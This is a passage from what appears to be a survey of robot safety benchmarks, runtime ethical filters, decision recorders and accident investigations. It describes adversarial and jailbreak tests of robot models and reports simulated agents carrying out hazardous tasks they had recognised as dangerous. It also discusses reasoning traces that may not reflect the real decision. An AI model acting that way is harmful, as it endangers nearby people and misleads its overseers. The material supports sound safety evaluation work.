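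Some current robots divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps and talks to people, while a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. This division lets an inspector read the instructions passing from one model to the other. But both models are neural networks, so most evidence about their behavior comes from tests.

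### Questions about dangerous situations

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense precautions that depend on what things are, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone allergic to them. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, is named after the author of the three laws but does not assume that his laws are correct.

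The questions come from three kinds of material:

- **Images:** a model adds a hazard to a photograph of an ordinary home or office, and then writes instructions for the scene.
- **Injuries:** a model turns reports from US hospital emergency departments into situations with safe and unsafe actions.
- **Dilemmas:** a model writes ethical problems, some of them based on science fiction.

In a typical question, a recycling robot working next to a curious child is instructed to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The model must classify the instruction as undesirable or not. Its score is the percentage of its answers that match the benchmark's 1,140 human judgements.

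Sermanet and colleagues also tried giving the model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language placed before the question. They generated many of the rules automatically from the edited images. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program then amended the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule gave a bad result and adding an exception. People add exceptions to SLEEC rules in a similar way, but here a model takes the participants' place.

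They ran each test twice. In the second, adversarial run, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal run | Adversarial run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
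| 128 generated rules, amended | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average for the longest constitution. Most of the improvement over having no constitution comes from the adversarial run. The gain in the normal run was about 4 percentage points. The researchers chose this constitution from 339 they had compared on the same benchmark. They also point out that the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage because it answered the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

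Constitutions appeal to inspectors because they are easy to read and change, but a network still interprets each rule. In a live demonstration, the model correctly flagged using a knife on a hand as a violation of its rule against harming living things. It also flagged cutting a banana, because it classified the banana as a fragile item. An inspector who had approved the rule about fragile items would not have predicted this result.

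Sermanet and colleagues also used a second model to check commands from a driving model that an attacker had already manipulated. With suitable prompts or constitutions, it caught all the harmful commands, but there were only seven, and a checker that rejected every command would have got the same score. They suggest placing the checker in a protected "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's body, but they did not build one.

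### Risks in video and limits of the robot's body

The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more of what a robot needs to know. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe three sets of questions, with answers from human raters. The researchers tested leading models of September 2025, which newer versions have since replaced.

The first set has 319 written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could respond by telling the grandmother. The model chooses the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of the robot's action and the severity of the injury that could still follow. The three best models identified the type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. Top scores were lower for the effect of the action (74%) and the severity of the injury that could still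 follow (66%), and a robot needs both answers to choose between actions.

The second set uses 287 generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to identify the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and its answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. For a fall or a spill, an error of that size could make the robot intervene too late.

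In the third set, a model receives an image and a physical limit of the robot, for example that each arm can carry 10 kg. It must point to the objects that the robot can safely handle. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Across 164 images, the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. They did worst on limits involving the gripper's shape and type.

This measure counts only unsafe answers, so a model that never pointed at anything would score perfectly. Jindal and colleagues therefore also checked how accurately their specially trained model pointed at objects, and found no significant change.

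### Tests in which the robot acts

A model can identify an action as dangerous and still carry it out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several tests of simulated household robots in which this happened. In SafeAgentBench (2024), which has 750 tasks, agents refused only 5% to 10% of the 450 hazardous ones. AgentSafe (2025) scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models with strong perception almost never refused a dangerous task, so the failure occurred between detecting the hazard and making the plan.

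According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), AgentSafe organises its hazards by Asimov's three laws, covering risks to people, the surroundings and the robot itself. It is separate from DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) more directly compares what agents know about risks with what they do. It covers twelve vision-language agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, and five vision-language-action models. In one setting, an agent controls a simulated robot and receives a prompt that does not mention safety. In the other, it only judges whether the same instructions are risky. If an agent calls an instruction risky but then carries it out, more training in recognising hazards is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

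The five vision-language-action models output arm commands directly, so their behaviour is the main evidence. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) similarly tests three such models (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5) in a simulator. It builds hazards into the tasks and records unsafe behaviour even when the robot completes the task. If only completed tasks counted, a robot that knocked over a candle while delivering a cup would score the same as one that delivered it safely.

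Developers also publish tests of their own models. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. One of its tests measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests for tools from the action model. Others measure whether it can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. Parada calls the reasoning model the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and responding to nearby people. It can stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this as a research feature that is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

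Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, along with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which measures how well a model resists attempts to trick a robot into misbehaving. The company reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That rate is impressive, but it covers deliberate attacks. The care robot's dilemma after a fall involves no attacker, and a model that resists every trick could still ignore its user's refusal.

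### Measuring how hard an ethical scenario is

A score of 90% means little unless the reader knows how difficult the questions were. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme that tries to measure this difficulty. It is also called ASIMOV, here short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values.

According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. Research teams are to build software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing difficulty. A test might begin with a clearly marked military vehicle in an empty field, then add civilians, and then make the markings harder to see. The results would show the level of difficulty at which a system began to fail, which is more informative than an average over easy and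 hard cases.

The programme does not build autonomous systems. DARPA describes the benchmarks as a foundation the programme will have laid "if successful". It defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and treats adherence to the commander's intent as central. A good score would therefore show that a system acts as a military organisation expects. Civilians in the area might judge the same conduct differently, so the choice of values needs separate validation.

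### Whether a stated reason explains the action

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that "thinks before taking action and shows its process", and Nvidia's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning for driving. The resulting traces look much like the record of a BDI agent, which lists the rule that selected the action. But a neural network generates its trace as text, and that text might have little influence on what the robot does.

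A trace is called faithful if the action really depends on the reasons it gives. Suppose a robot refuses to hand a cup to a child and writes that the coffee is hot. Researchers could test the explanation in two ways:

- **Change the trace.** They replace "hot" with "cold" in the text and let the model continue from there with the same image. If it still refuses, the stated temperature was probably not what decided the matter.
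- **Change the input.** They show the model a cup of cold coffee. If the trace now describes cold coffee but the robot still refuses, something else in the scene, perhaps the child, is causing the refusal.

Neither test is enough alone. If a robot follows an edited trace that contradicts what its camera shows, the trace controls its actions, but this creates a new weakness, because a mistake in the text could override what the robot sees.

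Jindal and colleagues ran a coarser experiment that changed how much reasoning the models produced. More reasoning generally reduced violations of the robot's physical limits, especially in smaller models, although GPT models did not improve steadily at the higher settings. The reasoning process therefore affects the answer. But because the experiment varied only the amount of reasoning, it cannot show that any stated reason was the real reason for an answer.

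One of their examples shows how a trace can help diagnose an error. The robot had to avoid anything hot from friction, and was instructed to point to the objects that met this constraint. The image showed a glowing, smoking climbing rope. In its trace, the model took the instruction as a request for objects that violated the constraint, and it then pointed to the rope. An engineer who saw only the final answer might have blamed the model's vision, but it had recognised the danger and reversed the task.

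The researchers then trained a model on 200 examples with a fixed pattern of reasoning. It had to list every object, mark each one as safe or unsafe, and point only to the safe ones. This model had the lowest violation rate of any tested, and its traces were about half as long. On the climbing rope, it pointed to exactly the five objects it had marked as safe.

A list like this is much easier to check than free-flowing text, because an inspector can compare each label with the image. In the rope example, the list marks a part of the rope coiled on the ground as unsafe and a tan rope coiled on the ground as safe. These may be two different ropes or the same rope described twice, which is worth checking before anyone relies on the answer.

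Agreement between the list and the answer is still weaker evidence than an edited trace would provide. Jindal and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct traces, then penalized it for pointing to forbidden objects. The penalty depended only on the points, so a model could avoid it with false reasoning as long as the answer was safe. An experimenter could test whether the answer depends on the list by changing one label from "safe" to "unsafe" and seeing whether the corresponding point disappeared.

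### Looking inside the network

Inspectors can also look for evidence in the network's internal activity. One common approach is to examine attention weights, which show how heavily the network weights each part of its input. Attention to a child's hand might be high just before the robot stops, for example. However, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) cites research by Jain and Wallace showing that attention weights often do not reflect what caused the output.

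Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening in the network. They look for a pattern of internal activity, often called a feature, that appears whenever some condition holds. They then strengthen or suppress the feature while the network runs, which is called steering. If the robot's behaviour changes as predicted, the feature helps cause that behaviour.

Suppose that strengthening a feature in a robot's controller makes its arm move more slowly. This would show that the feature affects speed, but a robot might slow down near a person for many reasons, including clutter on the table or an unfamiliar object. To link the feature to concern for people, researchers would have to show that it responds to people but not to furniture of the same size in the same position, and that suppressing it removes the caution around people without changing other movements.

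Even that result would concern only physical safety. Respecting a refusal is harder to locate because the correct action may be to stay still. The care robot stands still if it has understood that its user does not want help, but also if it has failed to notice the fall. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep the scene the same and vary only the user's answer.

### Putting readable rules around a learned controller

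If engineers cannot read the controller, they can place a readable component around it. The program that enforces SLEEC rules at runtime does this, as did the early ethical governor. The designs differ in how much of the ethical decision they take away from the network.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining the action model with a reasoning model, which judges whether an action makes sense, and with conventional controllers that limit force and prevent collisions. Engineers can verify the conventional controllers by established methods, but the reasoning model is still a neural network.

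*Mechanical Conscience*, by Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), proposes a mathematical filter between a controller and its motors. Each norm becomes a function that is negative when the robot violates it. If the controller proposes an action *u*₀, the filter chooses the action *u* that minimises

(*u* − *u*₀)² + η Ψ(*u*)

Here Ψ is a weighted total of the violations, and η determines how strongly the filter corrects them. The filter needs no information about how the controller works.

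The choice of η can determine whether the robot obeys a norm. Suppose the controller proposes moving at 1 m/s near a person, the limit is 0.4 m/s, and each metre per second above the limit counts as one unit of violation. With η = 0.5, the filter reduces the speed only to 0.75 m/s, which is still above the limit. The robot obeys the limit only if η is at least 1.2. An inspector would have to check this setting for every norm and situation. Adding up violations also brings back the weighted sum that the 2019 ethical layer had abandoned. Batzorig and colleagues support the idea with illustrative calculations, not tests on a robot in use.

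GRACE, the architecture proposed by Jahn and colleagues, separates the ethical decision more fully. It has three modules:

1. The moral module reads the situation and derives the permitted kinds of action from explicit reasons and priorities.
2. The decision-making module, which can be a neural network, chooses a specific action that it expects to be useful and permitted.
3. The guard checks that action and blocks it if it does not belong to a permitted kind.

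A moral advisor, either a person or a committee, corrects the system from outside. The advisor must say what kind of action it expected and why, so that each correction can become a new rule.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with a therapy chatbot that has a rule to protect private data, including the patient's location. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because of the privacy rule, the chatbot does nothing. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the moral module adds a rule to report such harm, ranked above the privacy rule. If the chatbot then tries to call someone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

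All of this is open to inspection, including the failure that led to the new rule. In the next step of the example, the patient asks the system not to intervene, and the system also has a rule to follow patients' explicit wishes. Nobody has ranked this rule against the duty to report harm, so the moral module permits both options. The decision-making module, which nobody can read, therefore settles the hardest ethical question in the example. The care robot would face the same problem if its user fell and refused help. Engineers could reduce the risk by making the system ask a person, if there is time, whenever its rules don't resolve such a conflict.

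The guard's check would also be harder on a robot. A phone number either belongs to an emergency service or does not, but whether a sequence of arm movements counts as "helping the person up gently" depends on the person's weight, injuries and reactions. Jahn and colleagues accept that this check may be "probabilistic at best". They report two early implementations, one using a language model and one using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They are still developing the full system and plan to measure how reliably it obeys norms and how much performance it loses.

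Temel's TRACE framework focuses on documenting decisions. Its four layers identify objects, infer what is happening, choose an action and monitor the result, and each layer records what it relied on. In one simulated case, TRACE recorded that a warehouse robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 m away and the estimated collision risk was 0.70. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 m away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An inspector can compare these thresholds with the site's safety rules.

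Temel tested TRACE on 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse. The main results were 98.6% for evidence traceability (the share of factors in a decision that the record links to sensor data) and 98.1% for reconstructability (the share of records that contain the action, the alternatives and the reason). The second figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would give 95.4%. It also gives values such as 96.6% for sets of 100 cycles, but each cycle can only pass or fail, so these percentages should be whole numbers. The paper lists much lower scores for other explanation methods, but Temel estimated these from the methods' designs without running them.

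Temel chose the rates at which the simulation introduced recording faults, such as a 3% chance of a corrupted link, so the scores partly reflect those choices. The scores also measure only whether the record is complete. If the neural network that identifies objects fails to detect a worker, TRACE doesn't record the worker. The robot drives on, and the log still contains an action, alternatives and a sound reason for continuing along an apparently empty aisle.

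## Recording decisions for accident investigators

After an accident, investigators can find out what a robot was deciding only if it kept a record. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders for this purpose since 1958. Airbus' *What is a black box and how does it work* (2024) explains that the recorders store flight data and cockpit sound, and can withstand fire, impact and immersion up to a certain level.

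*The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal state. Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who is responsible. They also thought robots were unlikely to win public trust without it. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it unethical for a robot not to have one.

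Like an aircraft's flight recorder, the robot version timestamps every record, sits in a rugged case and overwrites its oldest data when full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot interfere with the robot's operation.

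Pilots often discuss decisions aloud, and the cockpit voice recorder preserves what they say. A robot makes decisions in software, so its recorder has to capture the steps of each decision. Charisi and colleagues therefore consider the internal states of the ethical layer a crucial part of the record.

### What investigators need to reconstruct a choice

The ethical layer built in 2019 for the NAO robots logged each decision in enough detail to reconstruct it. The table applies its log to the earlier example, in which a person was walking towards a dangerous object, A, and the robot went to meet them at intercept point 2.

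| Logged item | In the example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and positions | The person is walking towards A | Whether the tracking system located everyone correctly |
| Beliefs | Both of the controller's tasks leave the person too close to danger | Why the robot looked for other tasks |
| Options | A, B and three intercept points | Whether the list left out a better option |
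| Scores | The person stays 1.9 m from danger with point 1 and 1.6 m with point 2 | Whether the predictions matched what happened |
| Rule and comparisons | The points tie on the person's safety, and point 2 is closer to the ordered objective | Why point 2 won |
| Command | Walk to point 2 | Whether the robot carried out its choice |

If the person was hurt after all, sensor data and motor commands alone would show where everyone was and that the robot walked to point 2, although point 1 would have kept the person further from danger. The simulation might have given point 1 too low a score, a programmer might have put the rules in the wrong order, or the module might have worked exactly as its designers intended. Each explanation would require a different repair, but the robot's movements would be the same in all three cases.

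The published description of the log does not list the thresholds among the logged items, yet the two points tied only because both were above the 1.5 m threshold. An investigator would therefore need the exact software version and its settings as well as the log.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her, and the board published its report in 2019.

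| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, but the system predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | Other object | It assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternately | It assumed at some moments that she was still and at others that she was moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It assumed that she was still, then that she was moving along the next lane |
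| 1.5 | Unknown object | It found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | It found her fully in the car's path, could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Whenever the system reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was steadily crossing the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

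Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. During that second, the system withheld any emergency response while it checked the hazard, and the car travelled almost 19 metres.

The recorded classifications and predicted paths led investigators to two design decisions, the loss of tracking history and the delay. With only the sensor readings and brake commands, they would have known that the car detected something 5.6 seconds before impact and hardly slowed down, and they might have suspected the brakes.

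The driving data did not show why the operator failed to intervene. Video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and the investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

### A common format for social robots

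Companies can use different log formats, which makes the logs harder for outsiders to read. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a free, open draft standard for robots that interact with people. The draft covers only the data and its format. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the draft as incomplete and invites comments.

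The recorder holds three types of record:

- One **meta data** record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- One **data data** record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many **robot data** records contain the operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, images, sound, user commands and decisions.

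Every record contains its size, the date, the time and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the contents to reveal errors. Robot data records also give the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's.

In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot records decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" and turns left to avoid something on its right. The same record contains readings from eight infrared sensors, so an investigator can check the stated reason against them. Six sensors read 0.05, while two neighbouring ones read 0.23 and 0.15.

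The format requires much less than this example contains. The sensor, motor and decision fields in a robot data record are all optional, so a record with little more than the times and a checksum would comply. A robot that logs its decisions may leave the reason blank. Manufacturers choose what the codes mean, so an investigator also needs their list of codes. The format has no fields for the options, scores and beliefs that the 2019 robot logged, so a manufacturer would have to put them in the fields reserved for its own data.

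The draft's recording intervals are also too long for some robots. It suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The dithering e-puck of 2014 re-evaluated its choice every half second. A recorder that stored its decisions every two seconds would have kept one in four and might have missed the changes in decision that caused the failure. A recorder for such a robot should store every decision as it occurs, as the draft already suggests for user commands.

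### Staged accidents

Few serious accidents with social robots are available to study, so researchers in Oxford and Bristol staged some for the RoboTIPS project. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the first, in which a care robot's elderly user has fallen. Only the person playing the user would know what was going to happen. The neighbour and paramedic would discover the scene as real witnesses do, and investigators from outside the project would then have one day to work out the cause.

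Winfield and colleagues' 2020 paper uses a fictional investigation to show what each kind of evidence can contribute. Rose slips off a chair while reaching into a cupboard, and her robot fails to call for help. The robot's recorder has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection.

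Only people could provide the remaining information. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet. The cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The paramedics judged from Rose's condition that she had been too weak to call to a robot more than two metres away.

The fictional team then tests each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. The robot did not cause the fall, and the bracelet would not have helped, because its signal also went through the hub. The team's first recommendations are a backup connection and a fault alert sent to an engineer, since Rose did not understand the robot's requests.

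The project staged the care-robot accident with a Pepper robot in July 2022, after a pilot in April. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the two investigators, specialists in accident investigation and robot safety, correctly worked out the robot's role. In June 2023, another team investigated a case in which a software virus had changed a toy dog's behaviour, distressing a girl who had become attached to it. The organisers staged only the investigation, not the harm to the child, and the team again found the cause from the recorder and the witnesses.

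These successes show that investigators could use the recorder, but not how much it helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without it.

### The exoskeleton accident

The staged accident with the most detailed published findings took place in February 2024. Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the scenario, a warehouse worker, Paul, wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to work unsupervised. A box then falls on his face, and another supervisor finds him unconscious.

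Volunteers played Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, while an expert represented the manufacturer. Two investigators, who had not seen the accident, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the recorder. The recorder was designed to store 12 values a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six gave the position, turning force and temperature of each elbow joint. The muscle readings were missing because of a fault on the day.

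Mike said that Paul had used the frame's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which supported Paul's account. However, the position data covered only the elbows, so it might have missed a push from the shoulders made without moving the elbows. The investigators also lacked the muscle readings, so they could not be confident, and they never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

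The second accident was easier to explain. Every recorded value dropped to zero when the box fell, which indicated a loss of power and matched Paul's statement that the frame had stopped responding. The investigators learned from interviews that he had not waited for a replacement supervisor. They recommended a fail-safe to prevent the frame from freezing under load, a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that workers must stop when a manager tells them to.

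A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators' debriefing therefore led to a proposal for a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, the data travelled to a laptop over Bluetooth, so a broken connection could also have stopped the heartbeat. A small backup recorder inside the frame, with its own battery, would help investigators tell the two faults apart.

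The investigators wished they had read the data before the interviews so they could have asked more specific questions. They also had trouble interpreting the data without an exoskeleton expert on the team. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues had already argued in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation with witnesses and experts, and that a robot's account of its own actions is not neutral.

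### Who can see the record

A complete record doesn't help an injured person if the manufacturer withholds it. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) points out that a family in Rose's position would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and he wants the law to require a standard recorder. The 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues adds that social robots had no equivalent of an air accident agency, and that the British regulators responsible for care homes and workplaces probably lacked the expertise to investigate them. It proposes a team with an independent leader and independent experts, plus one of the manufacturer's senior engineers to provide the logs and explain them.

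A crash in San Francisco shows why the leader should be independent. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. An engineering analysis commissioned by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

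The car had recorded the dragging, but not all regulators learned of it from Cruise. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on 24 October, it said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop. The department had heard about the later movement from another agency and received the longer video ten days after the first meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

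In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The following month, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

A better recorder would not have prevented this dispute. Investigators need a right to copy the original data themselves, so that the company under investigation cannot choose which part they see. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) predicts that the logging duties in European law will let investigators with partial access obtain more, but argues that these duties should not set the limits of an investigation.

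### Privacy, storage, tampering and liability

A recorder in a care robot would monitor someone's home all day, including visitors who never agreed to it. Overwriting old data limits how long the recordings last, and the draft standard makes sound and images optional. Winfield and colleagues, however, would ideally store both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's text. If the recogniser mistook the user's "yes" for a "no", investigators who had only the text would wrongly conclude that the user refused help. Keeping the audio for a short time and allowing access only after an incident would protect privacy without losing this evidence.

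Overwriting old data also solves the problem of limited storage, but it can destroy evidence. Images of the size in the draft's example, saved every ten seconds, would take up about 2.7 GB a day. A recorder that holds one day of data would lose the record of a fall if nobody found the person for two days. It could lock its data as soon as the robot detects an accident, but Rose's robot never detected her accident. The recorder could also lock its data when the user has not moved or replied for a long time.

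The checksum in the draft standard offers little protection against tampering. It can reveal accidental damage, but because it is non-cryptographic, anyone who changes a record can calculate a new checksum to match. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a stronger successor to the ethical black box for systems in which several autonomous agents act for different parties. It produces certified records using ledger technology, which makes later changes detectable but cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was made.

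Manufacturers may also fear that a detailed record will help people sue them. Aviation reduces this fear by limiting how information from major accident investigations may be used. According to Winfield and colleagues, it may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. They hope that robot manufacturers will likewise share data to improve safety, treating any company's accident as a concern for all of them.

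*AUDITA* instead proposes one record for both blame-free investigation and decisions about liability and insurance. This would help an injured person prove a claim, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to record as little as possible, particularly if the format leaves the decision fields optional. Requiring those fields by law would remove the option of omitting them, whichever approach a country adopts.

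### Logs of neural controllers

The Uber car's log showed its reasoning because the software passed named classifications and predicted paths from one part to the next. A vision-language-action model may not produce these intermediate labels, but its log can still include the images, the instruction, the network version and the movements it output. If a separate reasoning model plans the steps, the log can also include the instructions passed between the two models.

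This record shows what the network received and what it did, but not why. Logging the reasoning trace or the network's internal activity would help only partly, because the trace may not reflect how the network reached its decision and the activity is hard to interpret.

The log is more useful if it lets engineers repeat the decision. They could then run the same network on the recorded images and change one detail at a time to find out what the choice depended on.

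A replay needs much more complete data than the draft standard's occasional images. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose developers want sensor recordings, ideally lossless, along with its behaviour and control settings over time. If the network makes random choices, the recorder must store those too.

Engineers also need the network as it was at the moment of the accident. If the robot continues to learn afterwards and nobody has saved that version, they can no longer test the network that produced the decision. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) note in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that a system that learns changes its behaviour, which can also invalidate earlier verification.

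## How a robot explains its choices

A decision log can contain everything an investigator needs and still be useless to the person the decision affects. Someone lying on the floor who wonders why the robot is not calling for help needs a short answer immediately. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that produces such answers from the record of a BDI agent.

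### From log entries to a sentence

The prototype logs each important event as the agent runs, such as a new belief, a condition that proved true, the selection of a plan (a rule with a list of steps) or an action. When someone asks why the robot did something, the software works backwards:

1. It finds the action in the log.
2. It finds the most recent selection of a plan containing that action.
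3. It finds the beliefs that made the plan applicable, and the goal or event that the plan responded to.
4. It replaces each logical term with a phrase from a dictionary written by the developers.

The answer stops there by default. The user can click on a belief to see where it came from, such as a sensor reading or an earlier plan.

The invented entries below show what the ALMI care robot might record if it kept such a log and its user fell while the robot was cooking. The robot may switch between several intentions, so each entry includes the number of its intention.

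| Entry | Intention | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | New belief from the camera: a person is on the floor |
| 2 | 7 | New goal: respond to the fall |
| 3 | 7 | New beliefs from the microphone: the user can answer, and the user does not assent to a call |
| 4 | 7 | Condition true for the plan "hold call": person on the floor, able to answer, no assent |
| 5 | 7 | Selected the plan "hold call" |
| 6 | 4 | Action: turn off the hob |
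| 7 | 7 | Action: wait one minute |

If the user asks "why are you waiting?", the software starts at entry 7. It skips entry 6, which belongs to the cooking, and follows intention 7 back through entries 5, 4 and 2. The full answer would be "I am waiting because I want to respond to your fall, and I believe that you are on the floor, can answer me and have not agreed to a call." The user already knows most of this, and without those parts the answer is "I am waiting because you have not agreed to a call."

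The dictionary needs as much care as the rules. If a developer had translated "does not assent" as "you refused", the answer would be false whenever the user had said nothing, even though every log entry was correct.

Koeman and colleagues showed the developers of an oil rig inspection drone sample explanations from the drone, and the developers thought these would be useful to expert operators. The researchers have not formally evaluated the prototype with users. It also cannot yet answer questions about things the robot did not do. This is a serious gap for a care robot, because a worried relative is more likely to ask "why didn't you call?" than "why did you wait?"

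### What the listener needs to hear

The software needs some estimate of what people expect in order to leave out what they already know. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one case, its user asked it to load some cups into the dishwasher, and it went to open the dishwasher before touching the cups. The participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

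People preferred explanations that gave the key circumstance, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full. These scored 4.38 on average. Explanations that named only the overall goal scored 1.59, lower than even an overlong list of the robot's current beliefs, which scored 3.88.

People were also more likely to want an explanation when the action surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. But the fitted model implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would still want an explanation, so a robot should answer questions about ordinary actions too.

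Wang and colleagues propose that the robot keep a list, for each user, of which actions that user expects to follow which others. If the robot's next action is not one the user expects, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. This is simple to build, but the list records only actions, not the reasons for them. A care robot might explain once that it was waiting after its user fell because the user had declined help. If it later waited after another fall because it had lost its phone connection, it would offer no explanation, because waiting after a fall would already be on the list.

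### Why this and not that

People often ask why someone did one thing instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses that alternative to decide what to leave out of an explanation. The method represents the agent's options as a tree, with its main goal at the top, smaller goals below and actions at the ends of the branches. At some points the agent must complete every branch, and at others it chooses one.

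An explanation of an action can contain three kinds of factor: goals, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between available options. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
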